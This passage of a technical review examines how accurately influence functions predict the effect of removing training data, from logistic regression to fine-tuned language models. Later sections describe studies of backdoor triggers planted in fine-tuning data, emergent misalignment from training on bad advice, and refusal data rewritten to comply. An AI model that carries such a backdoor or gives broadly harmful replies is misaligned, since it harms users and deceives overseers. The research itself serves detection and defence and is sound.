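with each sum running over T. The Newton step updates the curvature before inverting it. For least squares it gives the exact answer, and for logistic regression it is usually close. But every new set T needs a new inverse, and the effects of separate examples no longer add up to the effect of the set.

The rescaled influence function that Rubinstein and Hopkins propose is a compromise. It takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds the results. In logistic regression this means multiplying each ordinary influence by 1/(1 − hᵢ), where

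hᵢ = p(1 − p) xᵢᵀ(nH)⁻¹xᵢ

and p is the predicted probability of a positive label. The extra computation is negligible once H⁻¹ is available.

The experiments tested the method on logistic regressions that classified images, sounds and emails, using features from pretrained networks or simple word counts. The model for one dataset of dog and fish pictures had 2,048 parameters and only 1,800 examples, and the model for a spam dataset had 3,294 parameters and 4,137 examples. Between 0.1% and 5% of the training data was removed, sometimes at random and sometimes in clusters, and the models were retrained. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects of removal. The rescaled versions gave estimates close to the true values in nearly every plot and agreed with the full Newton step.

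Two further tests support leverage as the explanation. On film reviews with 512 parameters, ordinary and rescaled influence functions agreed when there were many training examples, but only the rescaled ones stayed accurate as the training set shrank. On the dog and fish pictures, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularisation, which lowers leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. Ordinary influence functions greatly underestimated how much removing the copy would change the prediction for that image, so a search for bad labels that uses them could miss it.

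All of these tests used logistic regression. In a language model, a whole document adds curvature in many directions, so no single factor can correct its score. The method still needs an inverse Hessian, which may be infeasible to compute. The correction would probably matter most in fine-tuning, where a large model may learn from only a few thousand examples.

### How the error grows

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how these errors depend on the number of examples n, parameters d and removals k. Earlier guarantees assumed that the loss is strongly curved everywhere, which logistic regression satisfies only with a penalty. With the small penalties used in practice, the error bounds from those guarantees grow with n, so they could not explain why the methods work.

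The new analysis needs strong curvature only near the point where the Newton step lands, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the way there. For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and no penalty, it gives these rates, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors:

| Removed set | Error of the Newton step | Gap between influence function and Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd/n² | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |
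| Worst case | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

For random sets, dividing the error rates by the size of the change itself, about √(kd)/n, gives the relative error. For the influence function, this is about (k + d)/n, where k/n is the fraction of examples removed and d/n, the number of parameters per example, is the average leverage. For the Newton step, the relative error is only √(kd)/n, which is much smaller than the influence function's when k and d are far apart.

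The first part, k/n, comes from the lost curvature. Removing a random 20% of the examples leaves about 80% of the curvature, so the parameters move 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far as the influence function predicts. Rescaling by individual leverage doesn't correct for this, so Rubinstein and Hopkins also multiply by n/(n − k). In their tests on film reviews and on simulated data with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, this doubly rescaled version was substantially more accurate than the ordinary and singly rescaled versions, especially for large removals.

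The theorem assumes only that the best-fitting parameter vector has moderate length, so the rates are the same whether or not the labels come from the logistic regression model. Misspecification could still change the constants that the rates leave out.

The theorem requires k and d to be much smaller than √n. In that range, (k + d)/n is tiny and ordinary influence functions are already accurate, so the proof doesn't cover the high-dimensional cases where the correction matters most. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the same rates for random sets to hold in those cases with minor changes. For non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, their general result guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the Newton step, and retraining may reach a different one.

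### Groups of examples

Questions about training data often concern groups, such as everything from one website or one author. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the accuracy of this estimate for logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing many groups whose members were similar or shifted a prediction in the same direction.

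The sums ranked the groups very well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. But the predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, and usually too small. The main exception was for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

If m identical examples each have leverage h, the Newton step estimates that removing all of them has 1/(1 − mh) times the effect predicted by summing their scores. With h = 0.05, the factor is 1.05 for one copy, 2 for ten and 20 for nineteen. Each copy's score is low because it estimates the effect of removing that copy while the others remain. Removing every copy of a web page that appears many times in a training corpus could therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of the copies' scores suggests.

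Group scores can still rank groups well if this factor is similar for all of them. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain the high correlations this way, and random data would tend to behave like this. But if the factor varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose one group has a summed score of 1 and a total leverage of 0.9, while another has a summed score of 3 and a total leverage of 0.1. If each consists of identical examples, the actual effects are 10 and 3.3, so the scores put the groups in the wrong order. Rubinstein and Hopkins found a real case of poor ordering with pictures of cats and dogs, where the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how they chose the groups.

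The predicted effect of removing a group can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the influence function estimates that removing a group raises a prediction by 1 through one direction in parameter space and lowers it by 0.2 through another, for a net effect of +0.8. If the group supplies 90% of the curvature in the second direction and almost none in the first, the decrease through the second direction is ten times larger than estimated, and the actual effect is about 1 − 2 = −1. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which such reversals occur.

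They also tested naturally occurring groups in MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, by grouping examples by the crowdworker who wrote them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text, so the scores ranked the groups fairly well even though the model was poor. The classifier chose among three answers and was right only 50.4% of the time. It was almost certainly misspecified, because it ignored word order, which often decides whether one sentence follows from another.

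#### Interactions within a group

A more accurate estimate has to include interactions between examples. The effect of changing the weights can be written as a Taylor series, in which the first-order terms are the influence scores, the second-order terms describe pairs, and later terms describe larger combinations. For m copies of one example, the series is

1/(1 − mh) = 1 + mh + (mh)² + …

and influence functions keep only the 1. When mh is 0.5, adding the second term gives 1.5, against a true factor of 2. When mh is 0.9, it gives 1.9 against 10. A second-order method therefore helps least with a group that supplies nearly all the evidence on some point, which may be the group an investigator most wants to identify.

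Higher-order terms also require far more computation, because a million examples have about 500 billion pairs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method by Gunn that avoids listing the pairs. The method changes all the examples' weights together in random directions, measures the higher-order response, and combines the measurements to estimate the effect of deleting any chosen subset. The number of training runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, but with the inverse square of the permitted error.

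Gunn's guarantee depends on stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Stability concerns how smoothly training responds to changes in the weights on training examples, so a misspecified model can satisfy it. Liaw and colleagues found evidence of similar decay in a billion-parameter language model, but they masked words in its prompt. Training may respond less smoothly to removing documents than the model did to masking words.

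### How few examples support a conclusion

The groups so far were fixed in advance. One can also search for the smallest group whose removal would overturn a finding. Testing every possible group is impractical even for small datasets. There are about a billion ways to drop four observations out of 400, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use influence scores to make the search fast:

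1. Compute every observation's influence on the quantity of interest.
2. Sort the observations by influence.
3. Drop those that most support the finding, up to a chosen share α of the data, and add up the predicted changes.
4. Refit once without them to check the prediction.

Refitting the model without the selected examples shows whether removing that small set reverses the finding. If it doesn't, the linear estimate may have missed a more damaging set. In a simulated regression with 5,000 observations, the estimate was very accurate when less than 2.5% of them were removed.

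One example is a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to reduce business profit by 4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The scores predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95 dollars, to a gain of 0.40 dollars, and refitting without that household gave exactly this result. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

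The prediction was accurate because the regression had only two coefficients, so each household's leverage was tiny. The household had a large effect because its profit was far from the fitted value. Its squared effect, 24.5, is about 70% of the squared standard error, 34.6. Removing the household reduced the standard error to 3.19.

That first estimate was not statistically significant, so its fragility is not very surprising. But the Oregon Medicaid study shows that a statistically significant estimate can also be fragile. The study used a lottery for public health insurance to estimate the effect of coverage on health, and found that coverage lowered the share of people who rated their health as poor by 9.9 percentage points. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the estimate was more than five standard errors from zero. Yet removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, changed its sign.

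#### Signal, noise and sample size

Standard errors and this metric use the same influence scores, but they combine them differently. The infinitesimal jackknife adds up the squares of all the scores, while the metric adds up the most extreme scores on one side. Broderick and colleagues separate the result into three quantities:

- The signal, Δ, is how far the estimate must move to change the conclusion.
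- The noise, σ, is the root mean square of the influence scores, or √n times the sandwich standard error.
- The shape is the sum of the most extreme scores on one side, divided by nσ.

Under the linear estimate, dropping a share α of the examples can reverse the conclusion when Δ/σ is no larger than the shape. The shape lies between 0 and √(α(1 − α)), which is about 0.0995 for α = 1%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the shape at that α is 0.0266. By contrast, a 95% confidence interval rules out a change of size Δ when Δ/σ exceeds 1.96/√n. The shape does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, as this threshold does.

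If influence scores are normally distributed, dropping the most influential 1% of about 5,400 examples moves an estimate by the half-width of its confidence interval. With a million examples, the interval is narrower, and dropping the same percentage moves the estimate by almost 14 times the half-width.

This happens in correctly specified models too. Suppose a million measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, and the analyst fits a normal distribution to them. The standard error is 0.001, so the estimated mean is about 20 standard errors above zero. But dropping the highest 1% of the measurements lowers it to about −0.007. The data contain no outliers. The sign changes because the mean is small compared with the standard deviation, and more data would not help.

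Misspecification can make a conclusion more fragile, because approximation errors enlarge the residuals and so increase the noise. But fragility is not evidence of misspecification, and neither is a low linear datamodeling score.

Broderick and colleagues are concerned with differences between samples that are not random, such as people who refuse to answer or a policy that will apply to a different population. A standard error already describes variation between random samples. The metric would be too pessimistic for that purpose, since nobody expects the 155 most influential people to go missing together by chance. They recommend treating a fragile result as less likely to generalise, not discarding it. The concern is realistic for training data because developers filter their data deliberately, and a new filter may remove many documents of the same kind.

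One could apply the metric to a language model by setting f to the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies and estimating the smallest number of documents whose removal would reverse their ranking. Summed scores usually understate the effect of removing a group of similar documents, so the estimate might well miss cases where removing a few would reverse the ranking. The problems with seeds and unfinished training would also affect the estimate, and step 4 would require another training run.

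### Votes on a leaderboard

The metric is easier to apply to public leaderboards that rank language models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboard then gives each model a skill θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). This is a logistic regression with one parameter per language model, so refitting it is quick.

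Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used influence scores with a Newton correction to find votes whose removal would change the leader. They then refitted to confirm the change. Their results for five collections of votes on language models were:

| Dataset | Votes | Removals needed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
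| Arena 55k | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) |
| Arena with model judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

The figure of five votes out of 57,477 may only mean that the top two models were almost tied. Leaderboards differ a good deal in this respect, as the last two rows show. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. That took about 13 times as many changes on average, and in some datasets changing 5% of the votes was not enough.

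The skill model is probably misspecified, because it rates each language model with a single number, and one may be better at code while another is better at poetry. But a near-tie would be just as easy to reverse if the skill model were exactly right.

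## What tests on language models have found

Anyone can check a prediction about deleting votes from a leaderboard, because its skill model takes seconds to refit. Few people can retrain a language model often enough to check predictions about deleted training examples, so some researchers retrain small models or repeatedly fine-tune large ones on small datasets. Others check whether the top-ranked examples share a known property with the query, such as a grammatical construction, and whether a simple word search would also have found them.

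Retraining tests whether scores predict the effect of changing the data. Checking whether examples have the right property does not directly test any of the three meanings of "reliable", because an example can have that property and still have no effect on the model.

### Looking for a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained one model on all the training sentences and another without the sentences that had a chosen property, then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those queries, the removed sentences clearly mattered as a group. They then tested whether influence scores ranked those sentences near the top.

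The GPT-2-type models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, a model was also trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences that differed only in the construction being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and the measure was how many of the top ten had the property.

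Researchers compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and gives rare words more weight. The table shows results for the models trained on the most text.

| Property | Best influence method, share of top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
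| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect result on reflexives required only a word search. The two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for that word, and nearly every sentence containing it has the property. The same subtraction hurt BM25 on facts. When one sentence places Paris in France and the other places it in Germany, the subtraction leaves a search for "France", which finds many sentences that never mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the ranking used only the correct sentence.

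K-FAC was the best influence method on all four constructions, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues consider K-FAC the most consistent, but it failed a broader check on reflexives. That check requires sentences with the property to favour the correct member of a pair more, on average, than other sentences do.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. On Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These fragments point to a fault in the scores themselves, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the rescaling of gradients to unit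 length. The rescaling gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

The benchmark has 7,731 facts, but the results on facts come from only 52 in the openly licensed text and 261 in Wikipedia. These were the facts that the full model knew and the model trained without the relevant sentences did not. Few facts qualified because removing those sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, even on facts that the training text covered well. The study also used only one seed for each amount of training text, so it does not measure how much the percentages would vary between runs.

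#### Relevance and effect

If a thousand sentences in a corpus contain the same construction and any hundred of them would be enough to teach it, deleting one changes almost nothing. Its correct leave-one-out effect is close to zero, and an accurate method could rank it below an unusual sentence without the construction. An accurate method can therefore have low precision in the top ten, meaning that few of the ten highest-ranked sentences contain the construction. BM25 can achieve high precision without using the model, so precision in either direction is not evidence of whether the scores are right.

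Earlier work on tracing facts has the same limitation. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving text that states a queried fact. They also report that Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and found a supporting document among the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual queries. That cutoff is demanding, because the top 500 are only 0.01% of the 5 million sampled documents they ranked. Both results show that influence scores are poor at finding documents that state a given fact. But such a document need not be the one that made the model learn the fact, so the results do not show whether the scores predict the effects of retraining.

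### Removing the top-ranked sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect of removing top-ranked text from the training data. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained for 40 epochs on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they scored every sentence with EK-FAC and set aside those that contained the construction itself. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

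For comparison, the researchers removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Each retrained model had the same starting weights and data order as the original. Removing the top-ranked sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss, measured on sentence pairs not used to compute the scores, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

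Two more comparisons support this result. Removing the top-ranked sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on the others by only 0.3, so these sentences were not just generally useful. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence score.

Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction also had a smaller effect, in the five phenomena that had enough of them. A property check would have counted those sentences as the right answers. Removing them probably had less effect because many other sentences with the construction remained in the corpus.

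Dai and colleagues' result is good evidence that influence scores can pick out a large group of training sentences with an unusually large effect on retraining. They did not test whether the scores predict the size of that effect or the effect of any single sentence. They interpret the scores as sensitivities of the finished model, not as direct predictions of retraining. They also normalised the scores by gradient size, which loses information about magnitude, as TrackStar's rescaling does.

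### An early negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that the answer is mostly no. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then compared gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf with a method that uses no gradients and ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal activations are to those for the query.

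In one task, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 replies to harmful requests with varying numbers of harmless examples. The query was a harmful reply from the fine-tuned model, and a method succeeded if its top-ranked example was harmful. These are the success rates for Llama 2:

| Method | Half the data harmful | A quarter harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
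| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Activation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

In the last column, gradient similarity and LiSSA did worse than random choice, which would succeed 8% of the time, so they must have favoured harmless examples. Unusually long gradients on a few of those examples could explain this. The gradient methods also did worse than the other methods at matching sentences by emotion or by type of grammatical exercise. On arithmetic problems, all the methods succeeded at least 94% of the time.

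These are property checks, and activation similarity has an advantage in them because it measures resemblance directly. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method ranked highest, and the examples chosen by activation similarity gave better accuracy on the emotion and grammar tasks. This is evidence about how well the methods choose useful data, but not about how well they predict the effect of removing an example from the full set.

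They offer three explanations for the poor results.

1. Damping swamps the curvature, so that (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the scores reduce to gradient similarity.
2. It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients are unstable near the end.
3. Changes in the parameters do not track changes in behaviour.

LiSSA and gradient similarity gave nearly identical results in many of the tests, as the first explanation predicts. But the low rank of H in a model fine-tuned with LoRA is not enough to justify the approximation behind that explanation. Low rank means that H has no curvature in most directions, and the approximation is exact there, but training gradients tend to lie in the directions with curvature. In a direction with curvature 10 and damping λ = 0.1, the correct factor is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while the approximation gives 1/0.1 = 10. The approximation is therefore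 safe only if λ is large compared with the curvature in the directions where training gradients lie.

The evidence for the third explanation is that fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance (0.13), but the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores. A more serious problem is that the query was the loss on a particular reply, not the model's general tendency to comply.

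These experiments do not separate misspecification from other causes of unreliable scores. DataInf relies on the curvature matrix C, which both misspecification and memorised labels can distort, but it often performed no worse than gradient similarity, which uses no curvature matrix.

### Different questions, different rankings

Two years later, three of the same four researchers gave a different explanation. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that methods often disagree because they answer different counterfactual questions. Each question depends on three choices, which together they call a "specification": which behaviour to measure, how to change the training example, and how the model trains after the change.

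Choosing the wrong quantity to measure is a separate problem from statistical misspecification. Someone who measures influence on the loss over a whole reply, but wants to know about its final answer, has made this mistake even if the model is perfect. A precisely stated question can also have an exact answer when the model is badly misspecified.

The first experiments used a penalised logistic regression on clothing photographs, which is small enough for exact answers. The rankings of the training images differed clearly depending on whether a prediction was measured by its loss or by the model's output for the correct label, although both calculations were exact. The ranking after a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking after full refitting. When these choices were held fixed, scores based on the inverse Hessian became less accurate as the change in an example's weight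 grew. The scores therefore behaved as a derivative should, even though a linear classifier of photographs is almost certainly misspecified.

#### Tests on a language model

In one test, Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on school science questions with written explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that belonged to a different question. Influence scores from queries about the answer identified the wrong answers with an average precision (AUPRC) of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for queries about the loss on the explanation. Queries about the explanation loss were better at identifying the mismatched explanations. With these queries, gradient similarity reached 0.596, compared with 0.242 for a query about the answer.

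A second test used a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model answer incorrectly, but only in certain contexts. Other examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts with correct answers. The table gives the average precision for finding the poisoned examples. Random selection scored 0.105. TracIn adds up gradient similarities from several points in training, and LESS is a gradient method designed for selecting fine-tuning data.

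| Method | Loss on whole reply | Loss on explanation | Output for the answer | Margin over the next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Changing the query greatly changed every method's results, but results also differed greatly between methods given the same query. The choice of query therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

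Activation similarity, which had detected backdoors almost perfectly in 2024, scored 0.492 here, and its score varied widely between seeds. It also selected the harmless examples with triggers about twice as often as random selection did. The earlier tests had no such decoys, so a method could succeed by recognising the trigger.

Li and colleagues also retrained the model after removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest, with the output for the answer as the query. The backdoor then worked on about 5% of triggered prompts, down from 80.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on clean prompts barely changed. This is strong evidence that scores can find a group of examples whose removal has the desired effect. It doesn't help with the choice between H and G, because none of the four methods in the table uses either.

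### Interventions guided by scores

Fine-tuning takes little enough computation that researchers can repeatedly change the training data based on the scores and measure the result. Several recent studies have done this for safety-relevant behaviours.

#### Emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on harmful advice in one narrow area may start giving harmful replies about unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of the bad advice contributes more to this effect than the rest. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, and had another language model judge its replies to 44 questions. For each way of filtering the data, they trained with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

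After training on all the career advice, about 45% of the model's replies were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. In another test, the examples were sorted by score and divided into ten groups, and training used one group at a time. Misalignment increased with the score across the range, though not at every step. The highest-scoring group produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring group produced one about 20 points below.

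This is some of the best evidence that influence scores predict the results of retraining a large language model, since it covers the middle of the ranking as well as the extremes and averages over seeds. However, it tests only whether the scores predict the order of the effects, not their size. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature matrix contributed little, and the result cannot show whether G was a good substitute for H.

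A method can be better at recognising harmful text without being better at predicting its effect on a model. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

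Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, but some correlations on the career and education advice were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own. The seed correlations suggest that scores are fairly stable between training runs, but they don't measure stability across samples. Testing that would require a fresh set of advice from the same source.

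#### Asking about a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the query but kept the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature matrix. A query based on one reply's loss may favour training examples that share the reply's incidental wording, so they replaced the loss with the strength of the model's internal activation along a direction associated with a trait, such as "evil".

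In one study, researchers filtered four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores lowered a judge's rating of the misaligned trait, and ranking examples with a concept query generally worked better than ranking them with an ordinary query. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more misaligned than training on the full dataset. For the insecure-code dataset, training on all the examples gave an "evil" rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a rating about ten times higher.

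A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data kept by the best filter also gave an instruction score of 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. That filter scored each example by the dot product between its activations and the trait direction. It needed no gradients or Hessian and ran about 20 times faster than influence functions. But on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the gradient methods were more reliable.

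These experiments provide some evidence about retraining, but they mainly test whether a ranking is useful for filtering. A filter that uses no gradients succeeded, so good filtering is only weak evidence that a derivative is accurate.

#### Reweighting and rewriting

Filtering or reweighting training data by influence score has not always worked. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. For each of four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, they took the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 2.5% of examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the model. The effects were small, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help.

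The next test kept the same instructions but rewrote the replies, either to decline or to answer. This had large effects in the intended direction, larger than those of rewriting random examples.

In one version of the experiment on refusing harmful requests, OLMo2-7B trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841 on HarmBench. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score means the model is safer.

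| Change | Highest influence scores | Lowest influence scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The model tested as slightly less safe after doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples and slightly safer after doubling the weight of the lowest-scoring ones, the opposite of what was expected. But these differences of two or three hundredths could easily be noise on a benchmark with a few hundred requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring replies to comply had by far the largest effect. Rewriting them to refuse hurt performance on another benchmark, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

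Linear regression may explain why rewriting an example has more effect than deleting it. Deleting an example changes a prediction roughly in proportion to the example's residual times a curvature factor. Changing its label changes the prediction in proportion to the change in the label times the same factor. If the residual is 0.1 and the new label differs from the old by 5, rewriting has about 50 times the effect of deletion. A fine-tuned model already fits many of its examples closely, so deleting them has little effect, whereas rewriting them to contradict the originals introduces large errors.

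Only the reweighting experiment tests what an influence score predicts, and Luo and colleagues say explicitly that rewriting is not a finite version of that prediction. Their negative result conflicts less with Paulo and colleagues' positive one than it appears to. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the data, which moved the misalignment rate by 5 to 10 points, averaged over 12 runs. If the effect were proportional, removing 2.5% would move the rate by about one point, which would be hard to detect in a few runs. The amount removed can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% and found large effects. Their models learned grammar entirely from the corpus being filtered, whereas a pretrained model may already be able to refuse.

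### Has anyone varied misspecification itself?

None of these studies compares a correctly specified language model with a misspecified one. The ideal experiment would generate text from a known source, fit models too small to represent that source, and check the influence scores against retraining. A limited literature search found no such experiment on a language model.

The closest test found was on route planning rather than language models. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), a linear model predicted travel costs so that a planner could choose the shortest route across a four-by-four grid. The model was trained on 400 examples, some of them corrupted. The true costs were a polynomial of degree 1, 2 or 4 in the inputs, so the linear model was more misspecified at higher degrees. The researchers used influence scores to give harmful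 examples less weight, and measured regret, the extra cost of the chosen route over the best one. Averaged over 50 seeds, the best version of the method reduced regret by 15% at degree 2 (from 0.572 to 0.486) and by 17% at degree 4 (from 0.348 to 0.290).

The scores therefore stayed useful as misspecification increased. But the model was linear in its parameters, so R, the part of the Hessian H that G omits, was zero at every degree. The experiment could not have revealed the error that misspecification causes when G replaces H in a neural network. It also measured how much reweighting helped, which doesn't show whether the scores accurately predicted the effect of each change.

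The language-model tests can't isolate the effect of misspecification, because every model in them is probably misspecified and the other sources of error are also present. Sindlinger and colleagues varied the size of their models, but they varied the amount of training text at the same time, and larger models also have more flat directions. Even an accurate comparison with retraining would not identify the cause of the errors. Bae and colleagues divide such errors into five parts, none of which is specific to misspecification.

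The travel-cost experiment suggests a way to extend the test proposed in the previous discussion of seeds and unfinished training, in which a language model retrains on next tokens drawn from its own probabilities. One could keep the fitted model fixed and draw the tokens from progressively larger models instead. If the fitted model were small enough for exact calculation, one could compute scores with both H and G and compare each with retraining. If the scores based on G became less accurate as the source grew more complex, but those based on H did not, the omitted term R would be the likely cause. If both became less accurate together, there would have to be another cause, perhaps greater variation between seeds or errors that grow when removing an example is no longer a small change.
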